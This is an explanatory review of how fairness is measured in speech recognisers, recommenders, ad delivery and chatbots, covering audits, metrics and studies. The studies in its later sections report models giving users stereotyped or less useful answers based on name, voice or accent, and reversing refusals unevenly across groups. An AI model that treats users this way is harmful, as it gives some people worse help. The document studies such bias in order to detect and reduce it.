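Removing two layers reduced the computation the model needed and made it slightly more accurate overall, so a developer who looked only at the average would probably accept the change. But the error rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points, and no other group had a significant increase. With eight layers removed, the gap had nearly doubled in points, but the ratio had fallen slightly, so a company that tracked only the ratio would have concluded that the model was a little fairer.

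The hidden harm appeared only with the largest of three encoders. Pruning the smaller two raised the overall error rate immediately, so a developer would have noticed the damage. The hidden harm also did not appear on Common Voice, where accent gaps remained but the average error rate rose as soon as pruning began. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so a rise of 0.9 points could partly reflect random variation in training.

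Further training didn't close the gap. A low-compute form of fine-tuning lowered the error rate for every group but helped Asian speakers proportionally more, and the ratio for the unpruned model rose from 1.99 to 2.20. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues also tested speech models layer by layer and found that the layers that gave the most accurate transcripts tended to have the widest gaps between groups. Fine-tuning barely changed this, even with a method meant to improve fairness.

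### Which words are lost

A common objection to all these tests is that the word error rate weights every word equally, so it can exaggerate harmless mistakes and understate serious ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says "on the on the rise", which a recogniser transcribes as "on the rise". Leaving out two of the five words gives an error rate of 40 percent, but the meaning is intact. Conversely, if a patient answers "uh-uh" when a nurse asks about chest pain and the recogniser writes "mm-hm", the mistake reverses the answer but counts as one error in a conversation of perhaps 500 words.

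The choice of words to count can change which product looks best. *Decoding disparities* compared four recognisers on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients receiving care at home. Amazon's general recogniser had the lowest overall error rate, averaging 59 percent, but Amazon's medical version did better on medical names, getting 46 percent wrong compared with 61 percent for the general one. The general recogniser also had an error rate of 86 percent on utterances of fewer than five words, which include many of a patient's answers. This was partly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker.

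Comparing meanings, as ASTER does, can also miss a dangerous error in a single word. A more direct solution is to list the words that matter for a particular use and measure how often the recogniser gets them right for each group. This requires recordings in which enough people from each group say those words. Fair-Speech might be enough for a music player, but a hospital would need recordings of its own patients and staff, including the names of the drugs they use.

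## The view that recommenders should be tested for both sides

Unlike a speech recogniser, a recommender often harms people who aren't using it. If a music service fills every list with hits, listeners who prefer folk music get poor recommendations and folk musicians lose income. Some researchers therefore want tests to cover fairness both to those who receive recommendations (user-side fairness) and to those whose work, goods or profiles the system recommends (provider-side fairness).

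### Poor lists, missing names and skewed advertisements

Users lose out when a recommender predicts their tastes less accurately than other people's, and FairRec looks for groups that are badly served in this way. A recommender can also harm providers, such as teachers or job candidates, by giving them too little exposure. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that recommenders on online-course platforms over-exposed courses by teachers from the United States, which left teachers elsewhere with less exposure. Recruiters using hiring software give most of their attention to the top of the list, so a qualified candidate in 40th place may never be considered.

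Advertisements can reach people unequally without anyone intending it. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. On Facebook, advertisements compete in an automated auction, and an advertisement is more likely to win if the platform predicts that the user will click on it. If the platform predicts that men are more likely to click on a job advertisement, it will show the advertisement to more men. A small budget also buys more views from men when other advertisers bid more to reach women. Ali, Mislove and Bogen (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found that an advertisement's content and its budget both contributed to skewed delivery on Facebook.

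In a more recent case, a US state agency used Google search advertisements to promote a website for small-business owners and wanted to reach women and men equally. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports that in a campaign Google optimised for clicks, men received 55 percent of the views for which Google had inferred a gender. A second campaign, optimised for activity on the website, had no consistent skew. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause, but men clicked more often in the first campaign, so favouring them would have helped Google to maximise clicks.

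Regulators have begun to hold platforms responsible for discrimination in how their algorithms show job ads. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted Facebook's algorithm, which mainly showed "typically female professions" to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The campaign group Global Witness had run real job ads with gender-neutral pictures and wording (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). France's rights watchdog also found discrimination, but Meta rejected its decision (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*).

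### An audit with pairs of job advertisements

A platform accused of showing a job to too few women could reply that fewer women are qualified for it. US law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements, so this reply could matter in court. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to deal with it. They compared pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but that women hold at very different rates:

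| Job | Employer or trade with more women | Employer or trade with fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | Domino's (2% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | Nvidia (19% of all staff) |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | Leith Automotive (17.9% at car dealers) |

If a platform considers only qualifications, both advertisements in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The audit worked as follows:

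1. The team used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences with roughly equal numbers of women and men.
2. They showed both advertisements in a pair to the same audience at the same time, with a budget of $50 each. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who was online therefore affected both.
3. They compared the share of women among the views of each advertisement. Facebook reports gender, but LinkedIn reports only location, so the team included only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half.
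4. They repeated each comparison on three audiences, which gave nine comparisons per platform.

They tested each difference with a standard formula:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each advertisement's views that came from women, s is the share for both advertisements together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. A Z above 1.96 counts as a significant skew. If each advertisement had 1,000 views, with 55 percent from women for one and 45 percent for the other, Z would be about 4.5.

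On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew, and the platform showed the job that more women already do to relatively more women. On LinkedIn, one of the nine was significant, by a small margin. Nine tests of a fair platform would produce at least one false alarm about 37 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence of skew. LinkedIn may still have had a smaller skew that these tests missed. Its sales advertisements received only about 350 to 520 views each, and with 400 views per advertisement the gap has to reach about seven percentage points to be significant.

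The formula assumes that views are independent, which isn't true if the same people see an advertisement repeatedly. But Z was at least 11 for the sales jobs on Facebook. Repeated views alone could explain that only if each person had seen the advertisement about 30 times.

For these advertisements, Imana and colleagues asked the platforms to find likely applicants. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed, but seven of nine comparisons were still significant. The advertiser's instructions therefore explain only part of the skew. The audit can't show whether Facebook's predictions reflected real differences in interest between women and men, and it measured who saw the jobs, not who applied. It also cost nearly $5,000 to test one attribute on two platforms.

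### Why testing one side is not enough

*Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (Verma, Gao and Shah, 2020) uses Spotify to explain why fairness matters for both listeners and artists. If Spotify recommends only a few popular artists, less popular artists get little exposure, and listeners may eventually get bored. A test that compares groups of listeners could miss the lack of exposure, since every group might be equally happy with the hits. A test of artists' exposure could pass a service that plays songs at random, which would be useless to listeners.

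Meta's attempt to fix its housing advertisements is a practical example. After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids so that an advertisement's views match the make-up of its eligible audience more closely. The settlement measures the mismatch as

variance = ½ × the sum, over groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

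If an audience is half men and half women but men receive 40 percent of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent. The Justice Department said the court would oversee the targets until 27 June 2026.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf and hair care. They switched VRS on for one advertisement in each pair by labelling it as housing. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it.

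The comparison somewhat favours VRS, because the team couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience and estimated them by averaging the results of the VRS advertisements. Those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The result is still informative, because an advertisement for golf and one for a hair product would normally reach very different people, and VRS brought them close to the same mix.

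VRS would pass a test that measured only variance. But the advertisements with VRS reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02 percent more to reach each person. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. The gap narrowed partly because the better-served group saw it less, with no gain for the other group.

The settlement also counts views instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that delivery would count as perfectly equal if 100 men each saw an advertisement once and one woman saw it 100 times. A housing advertiser and a woman looking for a flat would both have reason to object.

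### How well a list serves its user

User-side tests usually measure how well each person's list matches their tastes, then compare the averages between groups. A common measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives a recommender credit for each relevant item, with more credit for items near the top, and divides the total by the score of the best possible order:

NDCG = Σ (relevance × weight of place) / the same sum for the best order

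The usual weight is 1/log₂(1 + rank), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third. Suppose a listener would enjoy two of the three songs on a list. If those songs come first and third, the list scores 1.50. The best order would put them first and second, for a score of 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.50/1.63, or 0.92. If they came second and third, the NDCG would be 0.69.

NDCG gives little information about how a recommender treats providers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that hiring software can have a high overall NDCG while systematically demoting one group of candidates.

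### Six songs of nearly equal relevance

Provider-side tests measure exposure, or expected attention. Suppose a service ranks six songs, three by musicians in group A and three by musicians in group B, strictly by relevance:

| Place | Group | Relevance | Weight of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | B | 0.76 | 0.39 |
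| 6 | B | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Group A receives 2.13 units of exposure and group B receives 1.17, a ratio of 0.55, though their average relevance differs by only 0.03. Because the service has to rank one song above another, it turns tiny differences in relevance into large differences in exposure.

The relevance scores come from a job-applicant example in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), by Singh and Joachims. That paper reports a 30 percent shortfall in women's exposure, but the weights it describes produce the 45 percent calculated here.

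Two lists can be almost equally good for the listener but have opposite effects on musicians, and a user-side test would hardly distinguish them. If the service moved group B's songs to the top and kept the order within each group, the NDCG would fall only from 1 to 0.989, but group B would then have the larger share of exposure.

The tester still has to choose a standard of fairness. Verma and colleagues describe one rule that requires equal average exposure for each group and another that requires exposure in proportion to average relevance. A third compares clicks with relevance, since musicians need people to play their songs as well as see them listed.

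Exposure is also an estimate. The weights above assume that attention falls slowly down the list. If it fell in proportion to 1/rank, the ratio would be 0.34. If a phone screen showed only three songs and nobody scrolled, the ratio would be 0. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) questions whether anyone can reliably estimate the exposure of every possible ranking, and proposes avoiding rankings whose exposure is unknown. A tester with access to the service's logs could instead check how far people scroll.

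### Why fairness and relevance scores disagree

Testing both sides produces at least two scores, and they often favour different recommenders. Suppose four listeners each get one recommendation from a catalogue of four songs. Everyone likes the hit. One listener also likes the first niche song, another likes the second, and nobody likes the third. Three recommenders could do the following:

| Recommender | Listeners who like their song | Songs recommended at least once |
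|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the hit | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Gives two listeners the niche songs they like | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Recommends every song once | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The second recommender is clearly better than the first, because more musicians get heard and no listener loses. Choosing between the second and the third requires judging how much a listener's enjoyment is worth compared with a musician's exposure. Economists call both Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither score can improve without making the other worse. Averaging the scores gives 0.875 for each, which hides this trade-off.

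Real relevance and fairness scores are harder to combine. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, explain that testers usually average relevance over individual users but calculate exposure across all the lists together. The two scores may also have very different ranges. If relevance varies between 0.1 and 0.2 across a set of recommenders and fairness varies between 0.2 and 0.9, fairness will largely determine the average of the two.

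The paper's alternative is to use data on what users liked to calculate the fairest result possible at each level of relevance. These results form a line called the Pareto frontier. The tester chooses a point on it based on how much weight to give fairness and relevance, then measures how far a recommender's scores are from that point. In the paper's illustration, model A has a higher average score than model C (0.55 against 0.50), but C is closer to the midpoint of the frontier (a distance of 0.38 against 0.58).

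The experiments covered four recommenders, three methods for making lists fairer and six datasets. Existing measures did not consistently agree with the distance to the frontier, especially on larger datasets and when the relevance measure depended on list order, as NDCG does. In further experiments with artificial recommendations and different weights, the new measure was more robust than existing joint measures.

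Agreement with the frontier is a good standard only for a tester who already accepts Pareto distance as the goal, and someone still has to choose the weight. The study also covers fairness between individual items, not between groups of people. A score for how evenly a service spreads exposure would be the same whether the neglected songs were mostly by women or mostly by men, so a company worried about discrimination would also need to compare groups.

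### A fair launch that doesn't last

Most tests examine a recommender at one point in time, using stored data. But today's recommendations influence what people play, and the service trains its next version on those plays. Guo and colleagues note that small biases can build up in this feedback loop, and Verma and colleagues warn that the loop could disadvantage future users.

A simple calculation shows how a service could pass a test at launch and fail it later. Suppose listeners like the songs of two groups of musicians equally, but group B starts with 0.95 times as much exposure as group A, and so gets 0.95 times as many plays. Each month, the service uses the previous month's plays to decide both how many places each group gets and how prominent those places are. In the next month, group B gets 0.95 times as many places, and each attracts 0.95 times as much attention. Its exposure ratio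 falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and the same thing happens every month:

| Months after launch | Group B's exposure compared with group A's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the service would pass for the first two months and fail in the third, even though the listeners' tastes never changed. The stored data would also make the decline look reasonable, because group B's songs would have fewer plays.

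Feedback loops don't always increase disparities. If plays affected only the number of places, the ratio would stay at 0.95. A developer therefore has to measure the effect, either by simulating several rounds of recommendations and retraining or by repeating the test after launch. For example, Corpus and Koenecke's weekly figures show that the click-maximising campaign favoured men throughout its 31 weeks, which a single week's data could not have established. They report that the skew persisted, but not that it grew.

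### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer services use a language model to interpret what a user wants, reorder a list or write the recommendations. These models contain assumptions from their training text. They might associate a name or writing style with certain tastes, even if the user has never mentioned belonging to a group. The wording of the prompt and the order of the candidates in it can also affect the result.

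Ma and colleagues distinguish four sources of bias and three possibilities for who is affected. Counting the studies they list for each combination gives:

| Source of bias | Users | Items and providers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social traits, such as sex or age | 13 | "Rarely studied explicitly" | 2 |
| Language and knowledge from training text | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Past behaviour and popularity | 4 | 1 | 4 |
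| Design of the system | 2 | 11 | 3 |

Only ten of the 48 entries are in the column for both sides, and a few studies have more than one entry. Ma and colleagues include a study in that column only if it measures or improves results for users and providers together, rather than just discussing them.

Researchers have often studied providers, but mainly to find out whether popular items crowd out obscure ones. Social bias against providers is hard to study, partly because of the missing labels. Ma and colleagues also point out that a benefit to providers is hard to define. A musician may gain from every play, while a job candidate who appears on 50 shortlists but gets no interviews gains very little. A tester would need a different measure for each market.

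Many tests of fairness to users change the user's stated sex or age and check how much the recommendations change. Others estimate whether the change makes the recommendations worse for that user. The second approach measures harm more directly, but it works only if the tester knows what the user wants. Tests for particular fields, such as job recommendation, can be more rigorous, but their measures don't transfer easily to other fields.

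### What equal exposure costs users

The main objection to provider-side tests is that they could lead a service to recommend things people don't want. Suppose group A has three songs with a relevance of 0.9 each, and group B has three with a relevance of 0.3 each. To equalise exposure, the service could put group A first in half of its lists and group B first in the other half. Average NDCG would fall from 1 to 0.87, and half of the lists would open with three songs the listener probably wouldn't enjoy.

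Alternating reduces ranking quality much less when the songs are nearly equal in relevance. In the earlier example, with relevance between 0.75 and 0.80, this would equalise exposure, raising group B's by about 40 percent. It would reduce the average NDCG only to 0.994, a drop few listeners would notice.

Another reply is to make exposure proportional to relevance, a goal of many of the measures that *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) examines. Group B would be due 96 percent as much exposure as group A in the near-tie, but a third as much when relevance is 0.3 against 0.9. Ranking strictly by relevance already gives group B 55 percent as much in both cases. The rule would therefore require more exposure for group B in the near-tie, where the change sacrifices little relevance, but not when listeners like its songs much less.

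That reply depends on accurate relevance scores. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* questions whether relevance is a valid stand-in for what an item deserves. A service that estimates relevance from past plays may give low scores to songs that few people have had the chance to hear. A proportional rule would then preserve the disadvantage it was meant to correct. The service can check for this by showing the neglected songs prominently to a random sample of users and seeing whether they play them.

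Costs also depend on how a company corrects the imbalance. Imana and colleagues replaced a single advertisement with separate ones for each group, each with its own budget. This reached more people in every group than Meta's VRS did and cost advertisers less. Corpus and Koenecke used a similar method on Google, where separate campaigns for women and men reduced men's share of views from 55.0 to 52.2 percent but cost more than advertising without gender targeting.

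Those campaigns left out everyone whose gender Google had not inferred. Including these people made the advertising cheaper, but men's share was then 54.7 percent, too close to the original figure to show a real improvement. An agency with a fixed budget would have to decide whether a more even audience is worth reaching fewer people.

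## The view that language systems should be tested on what people ask of them

BiasAsker tests chatbots with questions about whether one group is smarter than another, but most people want help with cover letters, recipes, homework and emails. A chatbot that declines to rank religions may still write a weaker cover letter for a woman than for a man. Some researchers therefore want testers to send ordinary requests and compare the answers that different people get.

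### Harms in everyday answers

Stereotypes can shape a model's answer even when nobody asks about a group. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played a model the same words in a man's voice and a woman's voice, and instructed it to act as a sales associate in a luxury shop. The model predicted that the man worked in finance and recommended watches. It predicted that the woman was a working mother and a "Mid-Tier Practical Buyer", and recommended accessories or shoes.

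Some users may get less friendly or less detailed answers than others. Suppose two people ask a model how to negotiate a pay rise. It gives one a salary range and a script, and tells the other to stay positive. Neither answer is offensive, but the first is much more useful. A model could also answer a question about drug doses for one user and refuse to answer it for another.

A person's dialect can also influence the answer. A model given "she be working" might respond as if the writer had little education, suggesting less skilled jobs or leaving out technical detail. An accent could have the same effect in a spoken conversation.

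Users can rarely notice these harms, because they see only their own answers. A woman with a bland cover letter cannot tell whether a man would have got a better one. A tester can find out by sending the same request on behalf of both.

### The person asking and the person described

Many tests look for bias about people mentioned in a prompt. For example, if a recruiter pastes in two CVs and asks which candidate is better, a tester can swap the names on the CVs and see whether the choice changes. But the model may also treat users differently depending on who they are. To test for that, the tester keeps the request the same and changes the information the model is given about the user.

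OpenAI calls fairness towards the user first-person fairness. A model could pass a test of fairness towards job candidates and fail one of first-person fairness, since training it to ignore the names on CVs need not stop it from using a customer's name to guess what career advice she wants. The harm also differs, because users read the model's answers and often act on them, while job candidates may never see what it wrote about them.

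Ordinary requests also leave more room for bias than direct questions. A yes-or-no question about a group allows few answers, but a request for a story requires the model to invent a character's job, income and family, and stereotypes can influence each choice. This does not settle whether short benchmarks predict bias in longer answers.

### Swapping the names of ChatGPT's users

OpenAI tested first-person fairness on real requests in 2024. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, and names often suggest a gender or an ethnic background. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the study covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, six language models and 66 tasks in nine domains. It worked roughly as follows:

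1. The team took requests that people had sent to ChatGPT.
2. They ran each request under different user names, such as one more common among women and one more common among men.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, compared the two responses and judged whether giving one to women and the other to men would reinforce a harmful stereotype.
4. GPT-4o also grouped the requests by task and described how the responses differed between groups.
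5. People rated some of the same kinds of response pairs, so that the team could check GPT-4o's judgements.

One request asked for five simple projects for "ECE". An older model suggested projects for early childhood education when given a woman's name, and for electrical and computer engineering when given a man's name. Both answers are polite and competent, and a filter for offensive language would not flag either.

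Some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance. Chance should also produce about as many pairs that reverse the stereotype, so a tester can subtract the reversals. If 30 pairs in 10,000 fit a stereotype and 20 reverse it, the net rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent.

OpenAI found no difference in overall quality between groups. Name-based differences contained a harmful stereotype in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 percent in some domains for older models. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks with long answers, with story writing at the top. In stories, the main character's gender tended to match the one the user's name suggested. Users with women's names also got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often.

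A rate of 0.1 percent still means about 1,000 stereotyped responses in a million requests. The rate also leaves out differences that the judge doesn't label as harmful stereotypes. If a model explained tax law to women in slightly simpler terms, few individual pairs of responses would look objectionable, but women would on average learn less from it.

GPT-4o's judgements closely matched people's on gender bias but less closely on some kinds of racial bias, so the gender results are more reliable. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, substantially reduced harmful stereotypes in the models tested. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of bias, at least as GPT-4o measures it.

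The test covers only some of the ways a chatbot can learn about its users. A user who mentions a mosque, a wheelchair or a grandchild reveals more than a first name would. OpenAI acknowledges that many people don't share their names and that other information probably also affects the answers. The study focused on English and common US names.

### The test in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI turned the study into a repeatable test and was still reporting the results in 2026 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In each conversation, the user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates the differences between the responses. The test uses more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased responses to them.

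In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, or slightly better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported that GPT-5.5 was on a par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test shows no clear progress across these four releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced a much more capable model in September, so the April result doesn't describe OpenAI's newest systems.

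A lack of measurable progress could mean that little bias was left to remove, or that the test is too small to detect the change. If a model gave net-stereotyped answers to 1 percent of 600 prompts, that would be six cases, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. Halving the bias would be hard to distinguish from chance unless OpenAI ran each prompt many times.

The published figure also depends on OpenAI's assumption that the prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. OpenAI divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use, but it selected the prompts using GPT-4o-mini's failures. A newer model may have different weaknesses, so its bias on ordinary requests could be more or less than a tenth of its score.

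The system cards compare only names associated with men and women, the comparison for which GPT-4o's judgements are most reliable. However, a developer who relied on this test alone could release a model that gives Black users worse answers.

### Different answers without refusals

Refusals are the easiest form of unequal treatment to count, because the model either helps or doesn't. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, 2026) tested whether answers could differ between users even when a model refuses nobody. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and put a sentence about the user before each one, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional." Combining two ages, two genders and two origins (US-born or immigrant) gave eight versions of every request.

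They sent these to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B between December 2025 and January 2026, and collected one answer to each. The GPT-4 version was an old one, from early 2024. The prompts fixed the format and kept answers to about 150 words, which made tone easier to compare. The team counted polite phrases, discouraging words and hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and used a word-based program to score how positive each answer sounded.

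Neither model refused any of its 240 requests. This rules out large differences in refusal rates on this topic but not smaller ones, because each model answered only 30 requests per identity. A model that refused one group 9 percent of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of answering all 30 of that group's requests. Models are also unlikely to refuse requests for career advice, so the result is weak evidence about refusals of medical or legal questions.

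The largest differences in tone were these:

| Model | Measure | Lower average | Higher average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hedging | 0.40, older US-born women | 0.73, younger US-born men | 0.012 |
| GPT-4 | Hedging | 0.40, older US-born women | 0.77, younger immigrant men | 0.033 |
| Llama | Positive tone | 0.55, older immigrant women | 0.75, younger immigrant men | 0.047 |
| Llama | Positive tone | 0.55, older immigrant women | 0.79, younger US-born men | 0.070 |

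The hedging gap is small in practice. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every average it lists is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests the figures are counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedges in its 30 answers to younger US-born men and 12 in its 30 answers to older US-born women, a difference of one hedge for every three answers. Few readers would notice that, and some might prefer the more cautious advice.

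Chance could also explain these differences. The team compared all 28 pairs of the eight identities on four measures for both models, for a total of 224 tests. Even if identity had no effect on the models' responses, about 11 tests would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not correct for this, and they describe the results as exploratory. Their audit is a good reason to look beyond refusals, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 treats young men differently.

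### When the voice reveals the speaker

Someone who types can leave out their age and sex, but it is much harder to hide them in a spoken conversation. Audio language models may respond to a person's voice as well as to their words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues tested 12 of these models on human recordings. They controlled the words by using collections in which different people say the same thing:

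- For gender, 91 actors spoke the same 12 sentences with various emotions.
- For accent, 406 people with six different first languages read the same English paragraph.
- As a check on the accent results, 24 people, with a partly different set of first languages, each read the same 400 sentences.

The models had to suggest three hobbies for the speaker, write a short story, profile a customer in a luxury shop, write a casting memo about an actor, and review a job candidate. Another language model then picked out the details to compare, such as the hobbies or the character's occupation. A human checked 2,280 of these details and agreed with 97.2 percent of them.

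The distance measure compares how often each group gets each answer. Suppose a model suggests these hobbies:

| | Cooking | Yoga | Hiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| To women | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| To men | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 35% | 25% | 40% |

For each group, the tester adds up the differences from the average and halves the total:

group's distance = ½ × Σ |group's share − average share|

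The distance for women is ½ × (15 + 5 + 20), or 20 percentage points, and it is the same for men. The tester averages the groups' distances and divides by the largest possible value, which is 1 − 1/(number of groups). With two groups, that is one half, so the score is 20/0.5, or 40 out of 100. A score of 0 means both groups get the same mix of answers, and 100 means they have no answers in common.

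The highest score was 46, for the hobbies that a model called DeSTA suggested to women and men. With two groups, this score means the suggestions overlap by 54 percent, though Lin, Hirota and colleagues write that the answers barely overlap. The difference is still large. DeSTA more often suggested cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men.

Even a fair model would rarely score exactly zero, because chance makes the groups' answers differ a little. The team therefore used a permutation test. They randomly reassigned the speakers to groups, keeping each group's size unchanged, and recalculated the score. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a score as high as the real one.

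The team reassigned whole speakers rather than single recordings because each actor recorded about 80 clips, and clips from the same actor are not independent. They also corrected for the number of tests.

By this standard, 53 of the 60 combinations of model and task had a significant gender difference, but only 19 of 60 had a significant accent difference in the larger collection. The accent groups had far fewer recordings, so chance had more influence on their scores. The accent score of 16.4 for gemma-3n-E2B on hobby advice was not significant, while the gender score of only 0.57 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on casting was. Testers therefore need to report both the size of a difference and its significance.

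### Why the task changes the score

Average scores across the 12 models varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Gender | Accent, 406 speakers | Accent, 24 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby advice | 14.0 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Story | 12.1 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Luxury shopping | 10.6 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Casting memo | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Candidate review | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

A company that tested only candidate reviews might conclude that its model was almost unbiased. Lin, Hirota and colleagues explain that most models gave nearly everyone the same review, with middling competence and average pay. Four of the 12 models scored exactly zero for accent. Hobby advice allows a much wider range of answers, so the speaker's voice can affect them more.

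The low score for candidate reviews doesn't show that the models would be fair to real applicants. Every speaker in a comparison said the same neutral sentence or paragraph, which gave the models very little to assess. In a real interview, the model would have to choose between a good answer and a mediocre one, and an accent might influence that choice. A test in which different speakers read real interview answers aloud would be more informative.

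The high scores should also be read with caution, because several prompts encouraged the models to draw conclusions from the voice. In the casting prompt, the model was told to give a verdict based only on the actor's delivery, and in the hobby prompt it was told to use the "implicit context" of the recording. People who ask for hobby ideas usually say something about what they enjoy, so the model would have less to guess. *VIBE* uses realistic kinds of task, but its prompts don't come from real users.

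Transcription errors may also lead a model to answer speakers with different accents differently, because speech systems make more of these errors for some accents. The user gets a worse answer whatever the cause, but the developer would need a different remedy.

As in the career-advice audit, refusals revealed little. The distance between groups in refusal rates never exceeded 6.6 for any model and task, and a test that counted only refusals would have missed DeSTA's stereotyped hobbies. Most of the models had only two to eight billion parameters, and the only closed one was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so the exact scores may not apply to the larger voice assistants of late 2026.

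### Pushing back on a decision

A system can also start to treat users unequally after its first answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, had GPT-4o write short requests in which, for example, a job applicant describes their experience and asks whether they are suitable. Speech software then read each request in voices of different ages, genders and accents. The resulting recordings, about 7,200 in total, covered decisions about interviews, awards and work assignments, and recommendations of courses, careers and entertainment.

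The main measure for decisions is the average gap between groups in the chance of a "yes" when they speak the same words. For young and old voices, it ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 to 0.20 for the open model GLM-4-Voice. Accent had less effect than age in all four models, with gaps of 0.05 to 0.14. But the measure ignores the direction of each gap. If a model favoured the old voice for half the requests and the young voice for the other half, it could have a high score without disadvantaging either group overall.

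The recommendation scores are on a different scale, so they can't be used to judge whether recommendations are more biased than decisions. The paper's text also swaps the figures for GPT-4o Audio and Gemini. Its table gives GPT-4o Audio the smaller differences, at 0.47 to 0.52 compared with 0.64 to 0.71 for Gemini.

For the test of repeated turns, Wu and colleagues chose cases in which the first answer was "no" for every group. The speaker then objected and stressed the alternative, for up to four more turns. The table shows how often the model changed its decision:

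| Model | Young men | Young women | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71% | 69% | 88% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 91% | 84% | 95% |

A test that stopped after the first answer would have recorded equal treatment in all of these cases. But Qwen2.5-Omni would have reversed its refusal for 69% of the rejected young women who argued with it, compared with 88% of the rejected older men who did. People who expect a refusal to be final would do even worse, since they might not argue at all.

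The experiment covered only two open models and left out older women. The paper gives no margins of error for these percentages, so the two-point gap between young men and young women on Qwen2.5-Omni may be due to chance. The voices were synthetic, and speech software may not reproduce age convincingly. The results also show a problem for all applicants, because a model that reverses most of its hiring decisions when an applicant complains does not assess applicants reliably.

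### Testing on private conversations

Only the company that runs a chatbot can read its users' conversations, so outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's study on the same requests. Users may also object to researchers reading their medical questions or love letters, even for a good purpose. To protect privacy, OpenAI removed personal information and had GPT-4o analyse the conversations, so the researchers received only totals and general descriptions of tasks, such as "debug code".

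This protects users, but outsiders have to trust the company's account. OpenAI used two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, for the examples it published or showed to human raters. Other researchers can take requests from the same collections, swap the user's name and apply their own judge. The people in these collections may not be typical users, but their requests are closer to everyday use than sentences researchers make up.

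Researchers can also write realistic requests and publish them, as Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did with their career prompts, so that anyone can repeat the test on a new model. Like any fixed test set, published prompts can end up in training data, so testers would have to withhold some or replace them regularly.

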